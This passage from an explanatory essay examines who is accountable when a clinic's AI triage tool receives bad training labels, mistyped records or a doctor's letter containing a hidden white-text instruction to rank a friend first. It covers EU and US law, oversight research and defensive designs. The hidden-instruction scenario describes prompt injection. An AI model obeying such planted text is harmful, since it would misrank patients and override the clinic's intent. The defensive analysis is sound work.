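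Making an instruction visible removes most of the deceit, as Spader suggested, because the other side can object to it. But visibility helps only if someone reads the instruction. If the clinic's nurse sees only the ranking, a line in ordinary black type telling the software to put a patient first could have the same effect as a hidden one. The doctor would be more honest but would still have no right to direct the clinic's tool.

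The curator's conduct would be the hardest to expose. White text is suspicious once someone finds it, but every case the curator kept is genuine, and curators often have good reasons for leaving cases out, such as duplicates or missing records. An investigator would have to compare the excluded cases with the reasons the curator gave at the time, and check whether the curator had also removed insured patients for the same reasons. If the company never asked for reasons, it may be unable to tell whether the curator was dishonest or careless.

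## Legal duties for training data and input data

The company behind the clinic's tool will soon have less excuse under EU law for never asking its curator why some cases are missing. The AI Act will require companies to document how they selected, labeled and cleaned the training data for *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. The clinic's tool probably qualifies, although one that only sorted routine appointments might not.

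The Act divides duties over data mainly between two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Here the company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

### The provider's duty over training data

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train a system, to tune it and choose between versions (validation data), and to measure how well the final version works (testing data). The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also manage how people collect and label the data, and must check it for harmful biases and gaps. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, left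 these basic requirements in place.

Article 10 should reveal gaps like the missing instruction about chest pain. The company would probably have found the problem if it had reviewed a sample of cases with an emergency doctor. But the Article sets a standard for whole datasets, and "as far as possible" allows some mistakes, so one careless label among 50,000 would be unlikely to breach it.

Article 10 lists labeling only as one of the operations that the provider must manage. It does not require labelers to read their instructions or give them a right to report a gap. Any such duty or right depends on the labelers' contracts.

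### The deployer's duty over input data

The clinic's main duty over data is in Article 26(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. "To the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data," it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

The clinic clearly controls what its own clerk types. An outside doctor's letter is a harder case, because the clinic decides whether the tool reads the letter but not what the doctor writes. It makes sense to count that decision as control, because otherwise a clinic could avoid the duty by giving the tool only documents written by outsiders.

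Article 26(4) also sets a lower standard than Article 10, since it requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative but does not mention errors or completeness. If the clerk types a blood pressure of 120 instead of 210, the false figure is still relevant to the patient's urgency, and only a collection of records can be representative. A single false entry therefore does not clearly breach the duty, though a form that regularly left out older patients' symptoms probably would. EU data protection law applies more clearly to a single false entry, because it requires organizations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, but that duty also falls on the clinic rather than the clerk.

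The wording also fits a hidden instruction poorly. Relevance is an odd test for text that someone wrote to take over the software, though one could argue that the clinic should have kept an order to put a friend first away from the tool because it is irrelevant to medical urgency. Article 15 addresses the problem more directly by requiring providers to protect high-risk systems against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail and tampering with training data. The doctor who wrote the hidden line has no duty under either Article, because the doctor is neither the provider nor the deployer.

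Other parts of Article 26 partly fill this gap. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so if the provider tells clinics to have a second person confirm each blood pressure reading, a clinic that skips this step breaks the rule. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

Before using a high-risk system, employers must tell the workers who will be "subject to" it. A clerk who only types in records is arguably not subject to the system, so the clinic may not have to tell the clerk that it will read the entries. This omission is serious because clerks who do not know about the system have less reason to take the extra care it needs.

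### Suppliers and changes of role

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a clinic that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank its patients would become responsible under Article 10 for training data it had never seen.

The chatbot's maker would then have to give the clinic documentation, technical access and information about known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. AI companies can easily add this to their terms, which would leave the clinic with a duty it had no means of fulfilling. The clinic's only safe choice would be not to use the chatbot this way.

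Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A labeling contractor supplies a service, so the rule probably covers it, although the text does not mention labels. The provider could use the agreement to require the contractor to keep each labeler's answers and pass on their questions. The rule exempts third parties that release components to the public under a free and open-source license, so it may not cover a curator who publishes a dataset under such a license.

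The same typing mistake in a patient's record can fall under two of these Articles. When the tool reads the record, the clinic's duty under Article 26(4) applies. If the company later retrains the tool on the clinic's records, the company's stricter duty under Article 10 applies.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) entered into force on July 27, 2026. Its main effect on the legal duties for data is to delay them. According to the European Union, the main reasons for the regulation's changes were that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late.

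| Duty | Change in 2026 | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, training data | Minor; a rule on using sensitive data to find bias moved to a new Article 4a | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 25, suppliers and changes of role | More detail on what the first provider must hand over | The same dates |
| Article 26(4), input data | None | The same dates |
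| Article 4, staff knowledge of AI | Weaker | Already applies |

Annex III systems were originally due to follow these rules from August 2, 2026, so the clinic gained 16 months. If the company puts its tool on the market before the new date and never significantly changes the design, these duties do not apply to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

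The new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. The clinic could use this permission to check whether its records put some groups at a disadvantage, but it doesn't have to.

Article 4 once required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The rule covers staff and others who deal with the "operation and use" of a system on the organization's behalf. That probably includes the clerk but not a contractor's labelers, because they finish their work before anyone uses the tool.

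### Who can be fined

The Act's penalties apply to "operators," which include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A clerk or labeler working under someone else's authority is not an operator. A doctor who runs a practice alone could be one, so the distinction is between people who run an organization and people who work for it.

A large company that breaches its duties over data can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a clinic with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. The patient would receive none of that money and would need to claim compensation separately.

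### Liability for defective products in the EU

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985, lets injured people claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the old rules continue to govern earlier products.

Under the directive, software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable if the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and this caused death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. Discrimination alone does not make the manufacturer liable, so someone who lost a job offer because of biased labels would have to rely on another law.

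If bad labels made the clinic's tool unsafe, the company is liable even if it chose and supervised its labelers carefully. The patient does not need to identify the labeler who was wrong, so the company gains little by discarding each labeler's answers. It may avoid liability if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The labeling contractor's liability is less clear. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer, and a component can be intangible. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so the contractor could argue that labels are information, and that the finished tool contains parameters rather than labels. A company that supplies live data would have a harder time arguing this, because the directive lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system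 as an example of a component. Liability also requires that the manufacturer supplied the service itself or agreed to the connection.

In the case of the clerk's omission, the tool may not have been defective if it correctly ranked the patient whom the record described. However, manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses in concentration. A tool that treats an empty symptom field as "no symptoms" might well be defective for that reason, and the clerk's slip would not reduce what the company owes the patient. Nor would the company owe less if someone exploited a security weakness that made the tool defective. The directive is therefore consistent with the earlier argument that Cline could not use its attacker as an excuse.

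Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose required evidence or broke mandatory safety rules. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, injured people may need to show only that the tool was probably defective or that the defect was a likely cause of the injury. Once Article 10 applies, a breach may help them win their case, which could matter more to them than any fine.

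### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product rules mainly cover companies that make, import or sell products. A patient who believes the clinic was careless with its records has to use national law instead. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. Under the proposal, a claimant could have shown fault by proving that the user of a high-risk system had fed it irrelevant data under the user's control.

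Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would likely withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of Parliament's committees had also found the proposal premature and unnecessary. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official on October 6, 2025.

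*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate over AI liability to recent incidents involving AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

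Kokalari's reply does not help the clinic's patient, because the AI Act sets duties for organizations and lets authorities fine them but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The new product rules largely provide that right for harm caused by bad training data. Patients harmed by bad input data still depend on their own country's law, and the help they get with evidence will vary.

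### Employees and contractors in US law

In the United States, a patient would often sue for negligence. Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness on the job, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. If the clinic's clerk carelessly omits the chest pain, the patient can therefore sue the clinic. The patient can usually sue the clerk too, but seldom will, because the clinic has insurance and the clerk may have little money. The clinic might not be liable if the clerk changed a record for purely personal reasons, such as revenge on a neighbor.

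A business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it is liable for its own, such as choosing an obviously unfit contractor or giving bad instructions. If the clinic had used an outside typing service instead of a clerk, the patient might have to sue the service rather than the clinic, unless a court held that the clinic could not hand over its duty to keep proper records.

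The contractor rule matters more for labelers. If the company hires them through an outsourcing firm, the firm may be liable for its employees' mistakes, but the company is not automatically liable. Labeling platforms often classify their workers as independent contractors, which may make it even harder for the patient to recover damages from anyone able to pay.

Courts consider more than what the contract calls the worker when they decide whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor. A main factor is who has the right to control how the work is done. The same control over categories and instructions that helps excuse labelers therefore makes it harder for the buyer to claim that they were independent contractors.

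### Whether injured people have a remedy

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that US law offers very few remedies to people harmed by AI. Tschider counts data selection and training among the human choices behind a system, but warns that injured people will struggle to win claims against those who made those choices.

Negligence is hard to prove, partly because courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for AI developers. A developer may also argue that it could not have foreseen what its system did, and the injured person may be unable to show why the system did it. Product liability claims can fail because courts have often treated software as a service, to which product rules do not apply. Even where those rules apply, someone who claims that a design was defective may have to propose a reasonable alternative, which is hard without access to confidential information.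 Contracts between the companies involved can limit liability further, and a company can blame whoever was supposed to supervise the system. Tschider concludes that AI manufacturers can operate "with almost no risk."

In an invented example, a food company buys AI software to direct the machines that check whether its products are cooked. The software misses some undercooked food, and customers fall ill and sue the company. Tschider thinks holding the software's developer liable would make more sense, because the developer knows the most about how the software works and what could go wrong. Tschider also thinks courts should let claimants get past the early stages of a case by showing that the AI probably caused the injury. They could then obtain the developer's records.

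The argument is persuasive for training data. A patient in the United States would struggle to show that three labelers' answers led to a low ranking years later, especially because data attribution is still unreliable. The argument is less persuasive for input data. If the clerk left out the chest pain, the patient does not have to explain how the model works internally, and an expert may only need to rerun the tool with the missing line added. The claim is then about an ordinary clerical mistake, for which the clinic is liable.

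The law on software is also less settled than "almost no risk" suggests. Tschider cites a 2023 decision in which a federal court in California let product liability claims over social media sites go ahead. Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle too, because developers now know that unclear instructions produce bad labels, even if they cannot predict which patient will be harmed. These points weaken Tschider's general conclusion, but the mistakes that can affect the most people are still the hardest to prove.

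### The clinic's case under these rules

Suppose the clinic is in the EU, the company started selling the tool in 2029, and the company hired its labelers through a contractor.

| Person or organization | Fine under the AI Act? | Could the patient sue? | Discipline at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes, if it neglected its training data | Yes, if the tool was defective | Does not apply |
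| The labeling contractor | Doubtful | Perhaps, if labels count as a component | Does not apply |
| The company's curator and author of instructions | No | Rarely worthwhile | Yes |
| The labelers | No | Rarely worthwhile | Yes, or loss of future work |
| The clinic | Yes, if it neglected data it controlled | Yes, usually for carelessness under national law | Does not apply |
| The clerk | No | Depends on national law; rarely worthwhile | Yes |
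| The outside doctor | No | Yes, if the letter was careless or dishonest | Yes, by an employer or medical regulator |

If both the clerk and the labelers' instructions omitted the chest pain, the patient would have good reason to sue the company and the clinic. The company could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the clerk, though it might try to recover some of the money from the clinic. An authority could fine the company for the gap in its training data. The authority would have a weaker case against the clinic over one omission, unless the clinic had ignored the instructions for use or its records often lacked symptoms.

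In practice, the clerk, the labelers and the person who wrote the instructions would face only discipline. That discipline might not match each person's fault, since an employer can dismiss a clerk for a slip and keep a writer who ignored repeated questions. The AI Act does not protect the clerk, though employment law may.

### Whether duties belong with organizations

One reason to put these duties on organizations is that a company has the information and power to fix problems, which a labeler lacks. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, advises regulators to give each responsibility to the appropriate party in the chain, bearing in mind that some parties lack the power or resources to fix a problem. Organizations that use AI also need information from their suppliers and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best solve them.

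Legal scholars make a similar argument about cost. Tschider refers to the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A clerk who takes 20 seconds to reread each of the 30,000 records a clinic handles in a year would spend about 167 hours on the task. A required question about chest pain might take a technician a day to add and the clerk a few seconds per patient to answer. Only the clinic can order that change, so it makes sense for the clinic to pay for the resulting harm if it doesn't.

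Organizations can also buy insurance and compensate a seriously injured patient, which few clerks could do. A company that knows it will have to pay for harm caused by bad labels has a reason to give labelers more time.

One objection to making the clinic pay for every mistake is that individuals lose a reason to take care. The clerk may see little point in rereading a record, and a labeler whom no patient can identify has even less to fear. Tort law is supposed to discourage carelessness as well as compensate people, and it cannot do so for workers who are never held liable.

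This objection is weak in the clerk's case. The clerk can still lose the job, and a clinic that has to pay for mistakes has good reason to look for them. The threat of a lawsuit would do little more to prevent mistakes, because it would not give the clerk more time or a better form. It might even lead the clerk to hide a mistake that the clinic could have corrected before the patient was hurt.

The objection is stronger for labelers on platforms, who may never meet a manager and whose individual answers the company may have discarded. But suing the labelers would also require those answers. A company that kept them could find careless labelers and pay careful ones more, and it would have a reason to do both if it were liable for bad labels.

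Deliberate wrongdoing is different, because more time or a better form would not have stopped the doctor who hid an instruction in order to help a friend. The clinic should have guarded its tool, but the doctor should remain personally liable. Otherwise the clinic and the company could have to pay for harm the doctor planned, while the doctor pays nothing.

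## Oversight: whether it reaches the people who prepare inputs

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, so the clinic relies on the nurse who reviews the ranking to catch mistakes earlier. Her review is a form of *human oversight*, the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, interpret its output and intervene.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three such arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. The nurse is in the loop if rankings take effect only with her approval, and on the loop if they take effect automatically but she can change them. A medical director who reviews last month's rankings is over the loop.

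Research on oversight has concentrated on outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers treat reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system but have only begun to study how people do it in real workplaces. Overseers can also change inputs, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as one way to intervene in a running system. But an overseer such as a nurse will correct a record only if something makes her doubt it.

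### Whom the AI Act makes an overseer

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act cover oversight of high-risk systems, and they start to apply on the same dates as the duties over data. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

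The nurse is the obvious choice for overseer at the clinic. The clerk is an overseer only if the clinic assigns the clerk that role. These rules cover only the period of use, so they don't apply to the company's curator and labelers.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stop the system. This list does not mention input data. A lawyer could argue that nobody can interpret a ranking correctly without the patient's record, but that would only entitle the nurse to see the record the tool used and would not give her a way to check it.

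*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reads Article 14 more broadly. It suggests that organizations using language models to screen job applicants ask, among other things, whether an overseer can correct parsing errors, where the software has misread an application, and whether the system gives no answer when the input data do not match the population it is meant for. These suggestions are not law, but a clinic could usefully ask the same questions about its tool.

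The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The rule does not require the two people to use different sources, so if both compare a suspect's face with the same blurry still, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

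Article 26(5), on the European Commission's page, requires the clinic to stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The nurse's suspicions could therefore reach the people who prepared the training data, including whoever wrote the labeling instructions, but only if she notices a problem.

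### What an overseer can see

To catch a bad input, an overseer needs information from another source. Suppose the clerk types a blood pressure of 120 instead of 210, and the tool ranks the patient as low priority. The nurse opens the record, sees 120 and agrees with the ranking. Reading the record more carefully would not help, because it matches the ranking. If her screen shows only the ranking, she has even less chance of noticing the error.

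A wrong label can be easier to catch. If the record mentions chest pain and the tool still ranks the patient low, a nurse can see that something is wrong, though not whether the labels or something else in the model caused it. A hidden instruction falls in between, because she would probably question a patient with a sprained ankle at the top of the queue, but not one with vague stomach pain. In either case, she would not see the white text in the letter.

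Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that overseers with another source of information can catch some bad inputs. Child-protection hotline workers there decide which reports to investigate, using a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so the workers saw some wrong scores. A clerk who wrongly entered "none" would have had the same effect.

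*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared cases for which the tool showed a score between 11 and 15. Workers sent almost 60% of the cases for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They were less successful when the score shown was too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of the marked cases, and still investigated 57% of those marked by mistake.

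The workers had heard the calls, could look up the families' correct histories, and had learned to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these facts helped, but they studied past decisions and could not test each explanation. The workers' overrides corrected only individual decisions, while the faulty queries kept producing wrong scores. A nurse who talks to patients in the waiting room is in a similar position, unlike one who approves rankings from another building.

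Sometimes the overseer also prepares the inputs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes caseworkers who collect information about families, enter it into algorithms and use the results to make decisions. These caseworkers may know things about a family that were never entered. But if a caseworker enters wrong information because they misunderstood a family's situation, the same misunderstanding may make the resulting output look right to them.

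### Why overseers defer to the system

People often follow bad advice from automated systems even when they can see the evidence for themselves, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong on purpose, so the results do not show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

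Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. Doctors given correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given erroneous recommendations in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

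Warnings can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings.

However, the researchers in both trials put the errors in the recommendations, not in the patient descriptions. If the clerk at the clinic typed 120 instead of 210, three more models would receive the same 120, and the traffic light could well be green.

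### The case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can get around the first by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. The second assumes that people know when to overrule an algorithm, but most research suggests they judge this badly. The policies that take the third approach do not define "meaningful," and the usual ways of achieving it have worked poorly. For example, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

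A second complaint is that oversight makes faulty systems seem safe and moves the blame to the people who operate them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief and all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigators. Green holds the companies and the chief more responsible, because they chose to supply or use the system.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it, rather than rely on overseers. This could help with inputs because reviewers could ask who labeled the data and how staff will enter new facts, which an overseer usually arrives too late to ask.

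Later findings mostly support these doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. If the nurse did equally well with 1,000 rankings, ten of them wrong, she would catch about four of the wrong ones and question 99 correct ones, and she might soon stop questioning any.

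People may do better when they check data in their own field. *Detection and correction of data errors* (Klein, 2007) found that consulting actuaries were good at detecting errors in pension data, although this depended partly on their incentives and on how much an error mattered. The clinic might therefore benefit more from asking an experienced nurse to check unusual records than from asking her to approve every ranking.

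Rewards for finding errors can lead people to report errors that don't exist. Klein (2001), in *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms*, describes an experiment in which people calculated pensions from data with planted errors. Those who could win a prize for finding errors and had previously worked with mostly correct data raised more than seven false alarms on average. Every other group averaged fewer than one.

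### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a theory that sets two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The clinic's tool should respond to how badly patients need care, not to how profitable they are. A clerk's mistake can prevent this even if the software works perfectly, because the record is the tool's only source of information about the patient.

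Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or interacts with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects. Recording the name of the clerk who made an entry is not enough to meet this condition, because the name does not show that the clerk understood the tool.

The company's curator could reasonably satisfy the tracing condition if they know that the tool will rank patients, understand how the choice of cases affects the rankings, and can change that choice. A labeler who sees one case at a time and has no say over the categories could not. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also hold that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and an ordinary labeler has little of either. Three emergency doctors hired as labelers would have the moral and medical understanding,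 but probably not the technical understanding.

In one example, an employer uses AI to score video interviews with job applicants. The system learned from interviews with current employees and those employees' annual performance evaluations, so the managers who wrote the evaluations had in effect labeled the training data. Their names may be on every evaluation, but they could hardly have understood the system, because they wrote the evaluations before it existed, perhaps years before anyone planned it.

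The tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, which is too weak for a system with many sources of data. An engineer at the company might satisfy it even if no doctor had ever read the labeling instructions. Applying the condition to each important source would be better, so that somebody understands how people prepared its data and has the power to change them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure for oversight that could include the people who prepare inputs. It has a real-time layer, which corrects single outputs, a systemic layer, which monitors many outputs and can lead to retraining or redesign, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. A nurse who saw one low ranking for chest pain might think little of it, but a systemic overseer who saw 30 in a month would have good reason to check the labels.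 By then the tool would have ranked 30 patients too low, so it is worth acting earlier as well.

### Checks on entries

In *double entry*, two people separately type the same form, and a third resolves any differences. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed the data and 0.14% with double entry. If errors are independent, the chance that a record with 50 fields contains at least one is

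1 − 0.9971<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.14

with single entry and about 0.07 with double entry. Because the rates come from different studies, double entry may not have caused the whole difference.

Double data entry takes roughly twice as much typing and works only if both people have a written original to copy. It can't correct an original that is wrong or incomplete. Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 6.57% when people had to find facts in medical records rather than copy them from a form. A clerk who types while a patient describes symptoms has no written original, so a required question about chest pain would help more.

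Researchers disagree about whether double entry is worth the cost. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced errors in four drug trials but had little effect on the main results. That is reassuring for a trial, where one mistake barely changes the average, but not for a patient whose own blood pressure is recorded incorrectly. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes checking only a sample of the records, which is cheaper and shows how often clerks make mistakes but leaves most mistakes uncorrected.

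The clinic could instead use double entry only for the most important fields. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates in a large vaccine trial in the Philippines took six to seven months to stabilize and were especially high on some forms, including those for hospital admissions and serious adverse events. Extra checks therefore seem most useful for new forms and for facts that affect urgency.

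Range limits are a cheaper check, in which the software flags any value outside a plausible range, such as an adult weight of 10 kg. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* found women's weights from 1.8 to 477 kg in Canadian medical records, and suggests that some staff may have typed 10 instead of 100. But wrong values are often plausible, and a range limit would not catch an incorrect blood pressure of 120. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* reports that about 5% of weights were still wrong after an algorithm had removed the implausible ones.

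Software can also compare an entry with earlier ones. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* found implausible heights or weights in 0.13% of visit records, but 12.11% contradicted an earlier record by denying a history of high blood pressure. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a hospital system that warns staff when a child's weight differs from the last recorded value by about 10%. Such a check might catch the 120 if the patient's previous readings were all near 200. It would also flag some real changes, and staff who see too many false warnings learn to ignore them, as the operator of the Therac-25 did.

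### Records of where data came from

A good record shows where each piece of data came from, who changed it, when and why. At the clinic, it would keep the old value whenever somebody corrects a blood pressure reading. At the company, it would link each training case to its source, the labelers' separate answers and the version of the instructions they used.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, from records *about* it, such as training manuals and test plans. Software can collect many records automatically, but people have to write down their reasons. So the clinic's software supplier and the company would have to build the record into their systems, and employers would have to give staff time to complete it.

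These records help a company find related mistakes after the first one, though they seldom prevent the first. If a company discovers a gap in version 3 of its instructions, it can look up every case labeled under that version. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, but a survey like this can't show whether the records reduced harmful mistakes.

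### Documentation of labeling

Useful documentation of how people made a dataset would include the instructions, the labelers' qualifications, the time they had for each case, how often they disagreed and how the company merged their answers. The company would have to produce it, with help from the labeling contractor. Writing it might take a few days for one dataset, and much longer if nobody kept notes.

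The main benefit of written instructions comes when someone with the right knowledge reads them. An emergency doctor could notice within minutes that they do not mention chest pain, whereas a clinic manager might only see that they exist.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that companies increasingly use documentation, guidelines and similar tools. But the tools often do not suit the particular product, and efforts to involve data labelers frequently run into difficulties. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so the evidence that companies have adopted documentation is much stronger than the evidence that it improves their data.

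Documentation can also reassure people too easily. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of the labeled faces behind a supposed emotion-recognition system. Accurate labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system unless it then showed racial bias. Participants could judge whether a smiling face deserved the label "joy," but a nurse who sees a few correct labels from the clinic's tool would not know whether the rest overlook chest pain.

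### A protected way to report bad instructions

Labelers may notice a gap in the instructions before anyone else, but they often depend on people who could punish them for objecting. A protected reporting channel would let labelers mark a case as "the instructions do not fit" without losing pay or lowering their agreement score. The report would go to the person who wrote the instructions, who would have to answer by a deadline. A copy would go to the buyer so the contractor could not quietly discard the report.

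The buyer has to require this in the contract, because the contractor may worry that questions will make its work look bad. If labelers questioned 1% of 50,000 cases and each question took ten minutes to answer, the total would be about 83 hours. The real figure would probably be lower, since many labelers would ask about the same gap. Labelers would also need to be paid for the time they spend asking.

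The evidence for this measure is the weakest of the five. Interviews show that many labelers lack such a channel, but not how much the data would improve if they had one. The results Klein describes suggest that companies should not pay a bonus for each report, because this could produce many false alarms. It seems sensible to pay labelers only for the time they spend reporting. A company could test the measure cheaply by giving the channel to half of its labelers and having experts check a sample of labels from each half.

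Clerks could use a similar channel to report that a form has no field for symptoms. The channel would not help with slips, because a clerk who noticed one would correct it.

### Limits on untrusted text

A builder can restrict what a model is able to do rather than trust it to ignore instructions from strangers. If the model cannot run commands, an attacker cannot make it run them, however the instructions are worded. Cline's read-only rule for future automation is an example of such a restriction.

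The clinic's tool needs a different restriction, because an attacker wants to change the ranking itself. The company could have one program read each letter and fill in a fixed list of symptoms, with the sentence that supports each one. A second program would rank patients from the list without seeing the letter. "Put this patient first" is not a symptom, so the list would have no place for it. If the first program invented a symptom, the nurse could see that no sentence in the letter supported it.

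The company could also turn each letter into an image and have software read only the visible words, which would remove most white text. But this can introduce new errors. Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 0.74% for optical scanning, higher than for typing, although current software is probably better than the software in those older studies.

A fixed list also loses information. A doctor might write, "She never complains, so please take this seriously," and the list would have no field for it. The clinic could have the nurse read letters that do not fit the list, which would take time but preserve the doctor's judgment.

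These limits are well justified, since every model in the prompt-injection competition was vulnerable. But they don't protect against an ordinary lie. If the outside doctor writes in black type that a healthy friend has chest pain, the tool will move the friend up the queue, as a human reader probably would.

### The measures at the clinic

The table compares the nurse's review and the five earlier measures in three versions of the clinic's case. In the first, the labelers marked chest pain as routine because their instructions did not mention it. In the second, the clerk typed 120 instead of 210. In the third, an outside doctor hid an instruction to put a friend first.

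| Measure | Who must act | Wrong label | Mistyped blood pressure | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the ranking | Nurse | May help, if the record mentions chest pain | Helps only if she sees or measures the patient | Helps if the friend's symptoms look mild |
| Checks on entries | Clinic and its software supplier | No | Double entry helps if there is a written original; range limits do not | No |
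| Records of where data came from | Company and clinic | Help afterward to find similar cases | Help afterward to find the mistake | Help afterward to find the letter |
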